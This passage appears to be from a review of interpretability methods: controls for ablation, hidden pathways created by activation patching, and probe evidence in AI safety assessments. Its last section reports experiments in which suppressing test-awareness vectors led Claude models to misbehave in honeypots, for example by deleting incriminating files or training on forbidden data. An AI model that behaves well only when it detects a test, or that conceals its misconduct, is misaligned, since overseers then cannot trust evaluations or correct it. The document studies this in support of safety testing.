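
reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

A circuit is necessary to the extent that removing it does more harm than removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types:

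necessity = (accuracy without the random set - accuracy without S) / intact accuracy

To measure specificity, let Δ(A,B) be the fall in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit for task B. The specificity gap for A is

gap = Δ(A,A) - average of Δ(A,B) over the other five tasks

in percentage points. A gap near zero means that the task's own circuit is no more important to it than the circuits of other tasks.

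The researchers did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons. They scored components with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both estimate the effect of patching a component from how much its activation differs between a normal and an altered input, and how sensitive the output is to that activation. Reuse is the median over models and tasks, and the other columns are averages.

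| Components and scoring method | Reuse (%) | Necessity, zero ablation | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4 | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5 | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The first row shows a limit of random controls. Removing a task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks reduced accuracy more than removing a matched random set did, by 56 percent of intact accuracy. But on average across the tasks, removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm. With only the random control, a researcher would have had good reason to say that a circuit was important for addition, for example. That control showed that these components matter more than most, but it could not show which tasks they matter for.

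The circuits for different tasks overlap heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits: 14 whole MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads directed most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Such components may do general work that every task depends on.

Neuron circuits were much more specific, and mean ablation made the gap slightly larger. The measure controls well for differences in difficulty because it compares each task with itself. It also largely controls for some circuits doing more general damage than others. If Δ(A,B) were just the fragility of task A plus the harmfulness of circuit B, fragility would cancel within each gap and harmfulness would cancel in the average over all six tasks, so the average gap would be zero. The average could still be positive if fragile tasks had the most harmful circuits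 and the two effects multiplied, so the full set of 36 task and circuit combinations is more informative than the average.

The neuron circuits were not exclusive to their tasks, though. In Gemma-2-2B, removing another task's neuron circuit reduced accuracy on the addition, colour and ARC tasks by 26 to 31 percent, while removing a task's own circuit reduced it by at least 55 percent.

Neuron circuits also varied between examples. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 percent of the neurons important for any one example. Ablating only the recurring components can therefore look harmless. For indirect object identification in Gemma-2-2B, removing the 256 sparse autoencoder features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 percent. Removing the top features for each example separately lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12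 to 20 nats. The shared features seem to represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name change with the example.

The scoring method also affects which components a circuit includes. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. The main contrast between coarse and fine components still appeared with both methods. The preprint does not cover tasks with long answers, and its full set of results has no known replication.

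### Neurons for four kinds of task

Experiments on much larger models provide partial support for specific neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They grouped the tasks into language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, based on the brain network that each kind is thought to use in humans.

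Each task consists of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers used these pairs to estimate each neuron's importance and selected the top 0.1 percent for each task. They then ablated one task's neurons while the model worked on another task, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Leaving out the effect of ablating a task's neurons on that same task makes the test harder to pass, because the neurons have to matter for other tasks in the same domain.

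| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain (%) | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Each domain's tasks also suffered more from the removal of that domain's neurons than from the removal of another domain's. General damage can't explain this double dissociation among the four domains. The domains differed little in difficulty, since the intact models' average accuracy ranged only from 81 to 85 percent. The type of error also depended on which neurons were removed. Without the language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but largely kept their reasoning, while removing the physical reasoning neurons led them to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

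The overall figure of 25.9 percent mostly reflects formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Some of those pairs consist of the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to about 19 percent. The effect for social reasoning is much smaller than either figure.

The main ablation method may also understate damage to other domains. The researchers replaced each selected neuron's activation with its value on the other problem in the pair, so for 86 + 15 they might insert the value from 86 + 16. A neuron that plays the same general role in both problems has nearly the same value on both, so the replacement barely changes it and does little harm, even if the neuron is important. Zero and mean ablation would remove more of that general contribution. Han and colleagues report similar results with both, which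 makes it less likely that the main method hid damage.

Tasks in a domain also share features besides the reasoning they require. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt layout. To check whether such features explained the results, the researchers repeated their analysis of shared neurons on GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language tasks from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that shared vocabulary alone does not produce the finer divisions, though GPT-2 is so much weaker that it may also represent vocabulary and layout less well. Further controls for prompt similarity supported the same conclusion. The paper is a preprint with no known replication.

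### When the ablated model can barely function

General damage is a more serious problem in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about which parts of a language model make its activations resemble human brain activity. The researchers used brain scans of 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language. They gave the same text to six language models and used the models' last-layer activations to predict the activity at each point in the brain.

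To find parameters that matter for all three languages, the researchers trained a copy of each model on novels in each language. A parameter scored highly if it was large and the training loss was sensitive to it. They added each parameter's three scores, set the top 1 percent of parameters to zero, and called these the shared core. Without the core, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60.32 percent on average. The preprint concludes that the core is necessary for the resemblance between model and brain.

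However, removing the core also raised the perplexity of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 6.75 to 3,792,672.75. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, roughly 150,000 for Qwen2.5, so the ablated model was far worse than one that guessed at random. Damage this severe would probably have changed almost any measurement of the model, including how well its activations predict brain activity.

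In the preprint, removing randomly chosen parameters did less harm than removing the core, so the drop did not come merely from removing parameters. But the preprint did not match the two ablations on how much they damaged the model's language ability, so any equally damaging ablation might have had the same effect as removing the core.

The losses were also concentrated in brain regions known to process language. Uniform damage would also produce the largest losses there, because the intact models predicted activity best in those regions. If every correlation fell by 60 percent, a region with a correlation of 0.30 would lose 0.18 and one with 0.05 would lose 0.03.

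The evidence for language-specific parameters is better. The researchers also removed parameters that were much more important for one language than for the other two. In Mistral-8B, removing the parameters for a language reduced the predictions most for native speakers of that language. General damage would not easily explain this crossover, but the effects were smaller, and removing the English parameters also affected the predictions for French speakers, and vice versa.

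Comparing languages can't provide the same support for a shared core, because performance would drop in every language whether the ablation removed a core that serves them all or broke the whole model. A double dissociation would have to involve a capability outside language.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the damage to the model may explain part of the result and recommend two controls that they did not run. One is a dose-response experiment, which removes different shares of the parameters. The other is a matched-performance control, which removes different parameters but keeps the overall loss of language ability the same.

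### Dose-response curves

Dose-response experiments can show whether the target task fails before the network's other capabilities do. *Compressed Sensing* reports a simple one on Llama-3.1-8B, in which the researchers cumulatively removed heads from a single set.

| Mathematics heads removed | GSM8K | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -28.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | -30.7 | -0.1 |
| 3 | -33.8 | -0.4 |
| 4 | -39.6 | -0.5 |
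| 5 | -48.4 | -1.1 |

Removing the first head produced more than half of the final loss on GSM8K, with no measurable loss on the general tests. Removing the later heads caused more general damage. If a researcher had tested only a much larger set of heads, both scores might have collapsed, hiding the first head's specific effect. Jiang's comparison at 100 directions on Dyck, the bracket-counting task, had the same problem.

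A dose-response curve is not enough, because general damage also makes a fragile task fail before a robust one. In the earlier example of ten-step word problems, reducing each step's success rate from 98 to 97 percent would lower accuracy by about 8 points on word problems and 1 point on grammar. The researcher needs a second curve, from an ablation not aimed at the target, to see how far accuracy on the task normally falls for a given amount of general damage.

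### Matching the general damage

Matched-performance controls make this comparison directly. For the brain study, a researcher could first remove fewer core parameters, so that perplexity rose only from 6.75 to, say, 10. They could then remove random parameters instead, probably many more of them, until perplexity also reached 10. If the core ablation reduced the brain predictions by 30 percent and the random ablation by 8 percent (both figures are invented), perplexity could not explain the difference. If both reduced them by 30 percent, the test would have detected no special connection between the core and brain activity.

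Two ablations that remove the same number of components, or change the activations by the same amount, can do very different amounts of general damage.

Steering raises the same problem, with the multiplier α setting the strength of the intervention. Adding a large multiple of a refusal direction may make a model refuse more often, but it may also disrupt its answers to unrelated prompts, in which case some of the refusals could be part of a general change in behaviour. A suitable control would scale random directions until they change the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured, for example, by comparing next-token probabilities with and without steering. If the refusal direction still produces more refusals than the random directions, general disruption of that kind can't account for the difference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* cautions that its findings on whole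 components apply less directly to interventions on directions, so researchers have to measure the side effects of steering separately.

Of these controls, matching the general damage answers the objection best when a researcher has only one component or direction to test. It also requires the most computation. Using ten random sets at five doses each would mean testing 50 more ablated models on both the target task and the unrelated ones. For comparison, *Compressed Sensing* used 100 to 400 ablated models to find the heads, though it tested them on small samples.

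Two ablations matched on how much they reduce multiple-choice accuracy may still differ in how much they harm long written answers. The unrelated tasks should therefore include some with the same format, answer length and initial accuracy as the target task. For GSM8K, these could be problems that also require several written steps but no calculation. Researchers should report results for each task separately and leave out any task on which the intact model is close to chance.

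A double dissociation takes less work, since it can require as little as one more ablation and one more task, and it doesn't require equal damage. But it depends on finding a second component with the opposite effect, and there may be none for a component that many tasks share.

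## Interventions that work through a route the model does not normally use

When a researcher overwrites part of an activation, the model can give the predicted answer even if that part does not normally carry the property in question. The intervention can produce the answer through a hidden pathway, a computation that ordinary inputs do not trigger. Checking for general damage does not expose this, because the model still works and gives the answer the researcher expected.

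### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when a researcher patches a single direction. The patch changes only the activation's position along a unit vector v:

h' = h + (s·v - h·v)v

where s is the activation from the other input, the source. The patch can change the output only if the two inputs have different positions along v and a change along v can affect the output. A direction can meet these two conditions through unrelated parts. One part is disconnected: it varies with the input, but later layers ignore it. The other is dormant: it hardly varies on ordinary inputs, but the output would change if it did.

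Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + 1h₃ = x

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the number. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the source is 5.

| What the patch overwrites | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
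| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The two inputs lie at 1/√2 and 5/√2 along the last direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The change to h₁ does not affect the output, but the change to h₂ adds 4 to it. Since h₂ is zero on every ordinary input, the patch creates a new route from x to the output.

MLP layers in transformers can contain many such directions. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then multiplies them by a matrix to produce 768, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on later layers.

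Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task where the right answer is the name that occurs only once in the prompt. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as predicted. They ran one search inside the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both directions on new names and sentences.

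| What they patched | Fall in the preference for the right name (%) | Answers that switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole MLP layer | -8 | 0.0 |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

The preference is the difference between the two names' scores, so a fall of 100 percent means that the names score equally on average. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of the direction that has no effect by itself. If the layer carried the signal, patching the whole layer should work at least as well as patching the direction, but it slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream direction passed the same checks. For this direction, "disconnected" means having no effect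 on the three heads that copy the name. DAS even found an effective direction inside the MLP after Makelov and colleagues had replaced the layer's weights with random ones, so finding one there is poor evidence that the layer does anything for the task.

Makelov and colleagues offer the same explanation for why one can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it. ROME, a popular editing method, makes a small change to one MLP layer's output matrix. They showed that this change is often roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention hardly raised the probability of the new answer. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction, whether or not the layer normally supplies the fact.

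### The objection that this is not an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call such results interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these results as "discoveries about distributed representations".

Their main argument is geometrical. Activations vary in whatever directions the inputs move them, and those directions need not be at right angles to everything that later layers ignore, so even a direction that the network uses will usually have a disconnected part. In the copying network, the unit h₃ is the direction (0, 0, 1), which splits into (0, -0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part has no effect on the output, since 2 × (-0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching with the second part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5. Removing the disconnected part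 therefore makes h₃ look like an illusion too, even though it is the one unit that carries the signal.

The figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the second part at its reduced length. Rescaling that part to a unit vector gives 5 instead. But the same rescaling also gives 5 for the connected part of (1, 1, 0)/√2, so neither scaling lets the test single out the illusory direction in this network.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the same network can be described in different coordinates. Along (1, 1, 0)/√2, (-1, 1, 0)/√2 and h₃, the contributions to the output are x, -x and x. Described this way, the network makes several copies of its input, two of which cancel, and the supposedly illusory direction carries one of those two. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network but reply that in GPT-2 the change of coordinates would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream.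 Nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would also have to contain a cancelling pair, which they find implausible.

In the last part of their reply, Wu and colleagues dispute the evidence from real models. The MLP direction switched 4.2 percent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 percent right, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They object that the preference measure can suggest a large effect where the answer never changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. They also criticise a further experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, because such a direction may only return the source's answer.

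Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got nearly the same numbers, with 4 percent of answers switching for the MLP and 70 percent for the residual stream, so the dispute is about how to interpret them. Their example of 0.505 doesn't describe this case, because GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a fall of 46.7 percent brings that down to about 6 to 1. The MLP direction can clearly affect the output, but Wu and colleagues themselves conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. A researcher who required a high rate of switched answers would not have been misled here. This experiment could not show whether a high rate can also come from a hidden pathway.

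### Harmless and harmful divergence

An intervention can trigger a hidden pathway only by producing an activation, or a combination of activations, that ordinary inputs do not. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, preprint November 2025, later at ICLR 2026) examined how common this is. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper proves that if the natural region is convex and is not a box aligned with the axes, patching coordinates in this way will produce a point outside the region for some pair of activations.

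They then tested three common methods on language models: adding the difference between two groups' average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a variant of DAS. In all three cases, the altered activations differed more from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations differed from each other. This shows that divergence is common across methods, but not how often it changes a conclusion.

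Much of the departure from normal activations may be harmless. If later layers don't use a direction, an unusual value there doesn't affect the output. If they respond only to the sign of a coordinate, changing that coordinate from 2 to an unusual 5 also has no effect. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect a layer's overall output could still invalidate a claim about the individual units inside it.

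Their example of harmful divergence is a small network that separates class A from class B. It has three hidden units, and the third computes

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ - h₃ - h₄)

This unit outputs zero on all natural activations, which are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5). Adding this difference to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5), and the network now outputs A, as intended. But the first two units, which normally signal class A, output zero, and the whole signal comes from the third unit, which outputs 0.5.

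The same edit can look harmless in one context and change the network's behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value c, so that the scores after the edit are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and c - 0.5 for C. When c is 0, the network outputs A because it breaks ties in favour of A, and nothing seems wrong. When c is 1, it outputs C. With natural activations, C can't win until c exceeds 1.25, so the edit has made the network sensitive to a context that would otherwise not matter. A researcher who tested the edit only at c = 0 would miss this, and it is impossible to test a language model in every context.

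Grant and colleagues reduced divergence by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same property. With a small penalty, DAS worked as well as before on a 7-billion-parameter language model. But they caution that smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways, and they did not find a general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

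### Planted pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason, so there is nothing to check a warning sign against. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a preprint, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u·z - b)

where z is the input to an MLP layer after the intervention, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the largest value of u·z on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore silent on every prompt, but an intervention that pushes u·z past b activates it. Liu and Chen planted four kinds of pathway:

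- Silent: new units that feed straight into the model's output.
- Hijacked: extra input to one existing neuron.
- Distributed: extra input spread over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: extra input spread over 128 existing neurons, with each one held within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual.

The two main tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including whole-activation patches, average differences and several versions of DAS. They repeated each intervention with the planted pathways switched off. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the predicted answer only with the pathways on.

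In Liu and Chen's tests, the distance between an altered activation and natural ones was a poor guide to whether a successful intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism. They measured this distance in two main ways, as the distance to the nearest natural activation and as the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby ones. Among successful interventions on the pronoun task, the AUROC for picking out wrong-mechanism successes was between 0.21 and 0.46, and it never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Values below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to trigger a pathway the model does not normally use, while changing the answer through the model's own computation often takes a larger one. A researcher who trusted only interventions that stayed close to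 natural activations could therefore keep a larger share of the wrong-mechanism successes than of the genuine ones.

The experiments also show that a high success rate can come from hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that contained silent, hijacked or distributed pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mostly on those pathways. On verb agreement, the share ranged from under 8 percent in GPT-2 to 47–76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. The DAS training objective rewards any direction that gives the predicted answer, so it does not steer the search away from a planted route that is easier to use than the natural one.

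On the pronoun task in GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut the share of distributed alignment search (DAS) successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent. The success rate fell only from 94-98 percent to 87-89 percent. The penalty was not enough when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS still succeeded on 17 to 41 percent of examples, and at least 92 percent of those successes relied on a planted pathway.

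### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen propose looking at what happens after the intervention instead of at the altered activation. Their test first records the range of each later MLP neuron in ordinary runs that end in the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 percent at each end. It then repeats the intervention while forcing every neuron to stay within its range, one layer after another, and measures how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears:

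score = max(0, m - m_c) / M

where m is the preference after the intervention, m_c is the preference with the neurons clamped, and M is the typical preference on ordinary prompts. If the intervention gives "she" a lead of 4, clamping cuts the lead to 1 and a typical lead is 3, the score is 1. Divergence that later layers ignore scores zero.

The test worked well for silent, hijacked and distributed pathways, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. These pathways push individual neurons out of their ranges, which is what the test checks for, so Liu and Chen treat this result as a sanity check. In-range pathways are harder to detect, and the table gives the AUROC for wrong-mechanism successes through them. The last column is for a version of the test that can detect unusual combinations of activations. It first moves the later activations onto a flat surface fitted to nearby natural ones.

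| Model and task | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Clamping after the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
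| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The extra step helped on all three larger models, but the test still did no better than chance on Qwen2.5-7B's pronouns. The test covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at another position. Later layers can compensate for the clamping, which makes the score less exact.

Individual results were not very stable either. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration with the same settings on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the clamping test's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Averages over many configurations are therefore more informative than any single result.

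### Suspect successes in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then ran the clamping test on the same four models without planted pathways and counted a success as suspect if its score was above 1. For whole-activation patches, average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 percent of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B.

They also barred DAS from using the most important directions, in which case any success might seem suspicious. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded 24 to 33 percent of the time, depending on the task, without the direction it had first found and the one along which activations vary most. None of the 2,232 successes was suspect, probably because the genuine signal extends beyond a few directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

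Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same directions barred, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement (about 32 percent) were suspect, and with three more directions barred, 47 of 155 were. On pronouns, the counts were 10 of 71 with the original directions barred and 8 of 69 with the additional three. All of these cases came from interventions at the last word and involved normally active neurons whose activity was outside its usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates, because nobody can confirm that the model used an unnatural route without a planted pathway.

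The low rates elsewhere are good evidence only about pathways that the test can detect. In models with planted pathways, a score above 1 identified 80 to 94 percent of the interventions that succeeded through the three detectable kinds of wrong pathway, but at most 2.6 percent of those that succeeded through in-range pathways. The true rate at which interventions succeed for the wrong reason could therefore be higher than 0.8 percent.

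### Maps that can match any network to any algorithm

DAS looks for properties along straight directions. Some researchers allow more flexible maps between activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm, which makes a match easier to obtain. According to Grant and colleagues' summary, *The non-linear representation dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can align any algorithm with a neural network under a number of assumptions, including a powerful enough non-linear map.

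A powerful enough map can make patches succeed even when the network doesn't compute the property being patched. Suppose a network has memorised the correct verb for each of its sentences without computing whether the subject is plural. An unrestricted map could assign each activation a pair of labels, one for the subject's number and one for the rest of the sentence. To patch the number, a researcher replaces the first label and inverts the map to get a new activation. If the map assigns each new pair to an activation that leads to the right verb, every patch succeeds, but the map is computing the agreement, much as a powerful probe can compute a property by itself.

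This construction requires every sentence to have its own activation, so that the map is reversible, enough spare activations that lead to each verb, and a map that can store all these assignments. The rotations in ordinary DAS can't store an arbitrary list, so the result does not make their successes meaningless. But when a flexible map matches a network to an algorithm perfectly, the match may be due more to the map's flexibility than to how the network works.

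### What this means for ablation

Projecting out a direction can activate a dormant part just as patching can. In the copying network, projecting out (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, -x/2, x), and the output becomes 2(-x/2) + x = 0 for every input. The network seems to have lost the number, although h₃ still holds it and passes it on. Setting the component along that direction to its average instead doesn't solve the problem, because the output is then always the average of x.

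Ablation is safer than optimised patching mainly because of how researchers usually choose the direction. On ordinary inputs h₂ is always zero, so a linear probe with weight decay gives it no weight. The probe's direction is (1, 0, 1)/√2, and projecting that out removes x from both units that hold it. The difference between two groups' average activations also has no component along h₂. But DAS optimises a direction for its effect on the output, and a dormant part can supply that effect. Trying many directions and keeping the one whose removal changes the output most also selects for effect, and loses much of ablation's protection. Converting a probe's weights back from standardised activations loses much of it too, because this can give large weights to coordinates that hardly vary.

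The size of the change also affects whether an intervention works through a route the model does not normally use. Liu and Chen took DAS directions from the unmodified models and applied them to models with planted pathways, scaling the change by a factor of up to 4. On the pronoun task, 39 to 63 percent of the successes in the Pythia models relied mostly on silent, hijacked or distributed pathways, even though the directions came from models without these planted pathways. Steering with a large multiple of a direction is riskier in this way than projection, which never moves an activation past zero along that direction.

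Removing a whole component avoids directions that mix disconnected and dormant parts. Setting both h₁ and h₂ to zero leaves the copying network's output unchanged. But removing one of two components that normally cancel can still mislead. Grant and colleagues give the example of a network that decides by the sign of

y = h₁ - h₂ + h₃/2 + h₄/2

where h₁ and h₂ are equal on every input. For the activation (3, 3, 1, 1), y is 1. Setting h₁ to zero makes it -2 and reverses the decision, although the pair contributes nothing on ordinary inputs. Removing both leaves y at 1. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, unless the activations vary in only a few dimensions.

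A hidden pathway is also less likely to mimic a successful ablation than a successful patch. A successful patch produces one particular answer, and an optimiser can search for a route to it. An ablation usually counts as successful when performance falls, which can happen in many ways, including through unfamiliar replacement values. Hidden pathways are therefore another reason to doubt that a fall in performance reveals a component's function, but probably not the main one. Liu and Chen's experiments don't settle how often hidden pathways affect ablations, because they didn't include any ablations.

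Their clamping test could be adapted to check whether an ablation changes a model's answer by causing unusual activity in later neurons. Suppose a model chooses "greets" for a plural subject after an ablation. A researcher could clamp the later neurons to their ranges in ordinary runs that end in "greets". If the wrong answer disappears, it depended on activity outside those ranges, and the loss of information about the subject is not enough to explain it. If the wrong answer remains, an unusual combination of ordinary values could still be responsible.

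## Probe and ablation evidence in safety assessments of language models

Developers test new language models for dangerous behaviour before release, but a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Sometimes a model writes that a scenario looks like a test, which researchers call verbalised awareness, but it may also detect a test without mentioning it. To find out how much detection affects behaviour, developers look for directions in the activations that represent being tested, subtract them during a safety test, and see whether the model behaves worse.

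If a model behaves worse after developers subtract the directions thought to represent test awareness from its activations, the ordinary test results may make it look safer than it is. If it doesn't, developers have some reason to trust those results. Both conclusions hold only if the directions represent test awareness, subtracting them removes it, and nothing else relevant changes. The main evidence comes from developers' own reports on models whose activations outsiders can't inspect, so there are no independent replications.

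### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report published with the model, describes such experiments. The main test used 100 honeypots, artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Without any intervention, the model mentioned being tested in over 80 percent of them and misbehaved in none.

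Ten of the researchers' 14 vectors were features from a sparse autoencoder. Four of these features had become much more active on misalignment tests in the later stages of training, and were labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The researchers found the other six less systematically, for example by looking for features that were active when the model mentioned a test. The remaining four vectors came from pairs of prompts. The researchers computed one of them by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

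Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8 or 9 percent with the most effective vectors, but with most vectors it stayed at zero or rose to between 1 and 5 percent. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features from the autoencoder, scaled to the same length as the ten chosen ones. This caused a smaller drop in mentions of tests and produced no misaligned actions.

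The control makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of that size would have produced the largest effects. It is less informative about small effects, because a vector that causes misaligned actions in 3 percent of scenarios would still have about a 5 percent chance of causing none in 100 independent scenarios. Anthropic also did not scale the four prompt-pair vectors to a standard length, so the random features match only the autoencoder features in size.

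General disruption is harder to rule out. The researchers chose steering strengths that had large effects without making the model incoherent, and they excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. But a model can reason worse without producing nonsense, and the account of these experiments includes no separate test of capability. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which was unusual for its misaligned responses. Anthropic suggests that the intervention may have degraded its reasoning. Confusion doesn't explain another case well, because the steered model trained a classifier on data marked "do not use" and wrote that this violated the policy.

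The vectors might also represent more than test awareness. Anthropic considers whether they also represent ethical behaviour, but thinks this unlikely because the prompt pairs do not refer to good or bad conduct and the features do not seem to encode ethics. This argument is weaker for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which makes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. Many of the scenarios involve fraud or concealment, so suppressing the feature could make the model worse at recognising wrongdoing, whether or not it also makes the model less aware of being tested.

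The effect varied between tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, or only one or a few cases. On a test about financial crimes, it had no effect. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to suppression, and in some conditions it misbehaved more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate on the honeypots was about 11 percent. The steered final version stayed below that rate. Anthropic concluded that the model's avoidance of misaligned behaviour is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness".

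The researchers also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without intervention. They ran the earlier version ten times on each honeypot and looked at the responses that did not mention a test. Activity in four of the features separated aligned from misaligned responses better than chance, but only weakly. Anthropic acknowledges that the features explain only a small part of the variation in behaviour.

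### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

The experiments on two later models used only vectors from contrasting prompts and changed the random control. The table compares all three.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors suppressed | 10 features, 4 prompt contrasts | 4 prompt contrasts | 3 prompt contrasts |
| Controls | 10 random features | Contrasts between unrelated sentences | Contrasts between unrelated sentences |
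| Main result | Misaligned actions rose from 0 to at most 8–9% of honeypots | One vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour | All three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour |
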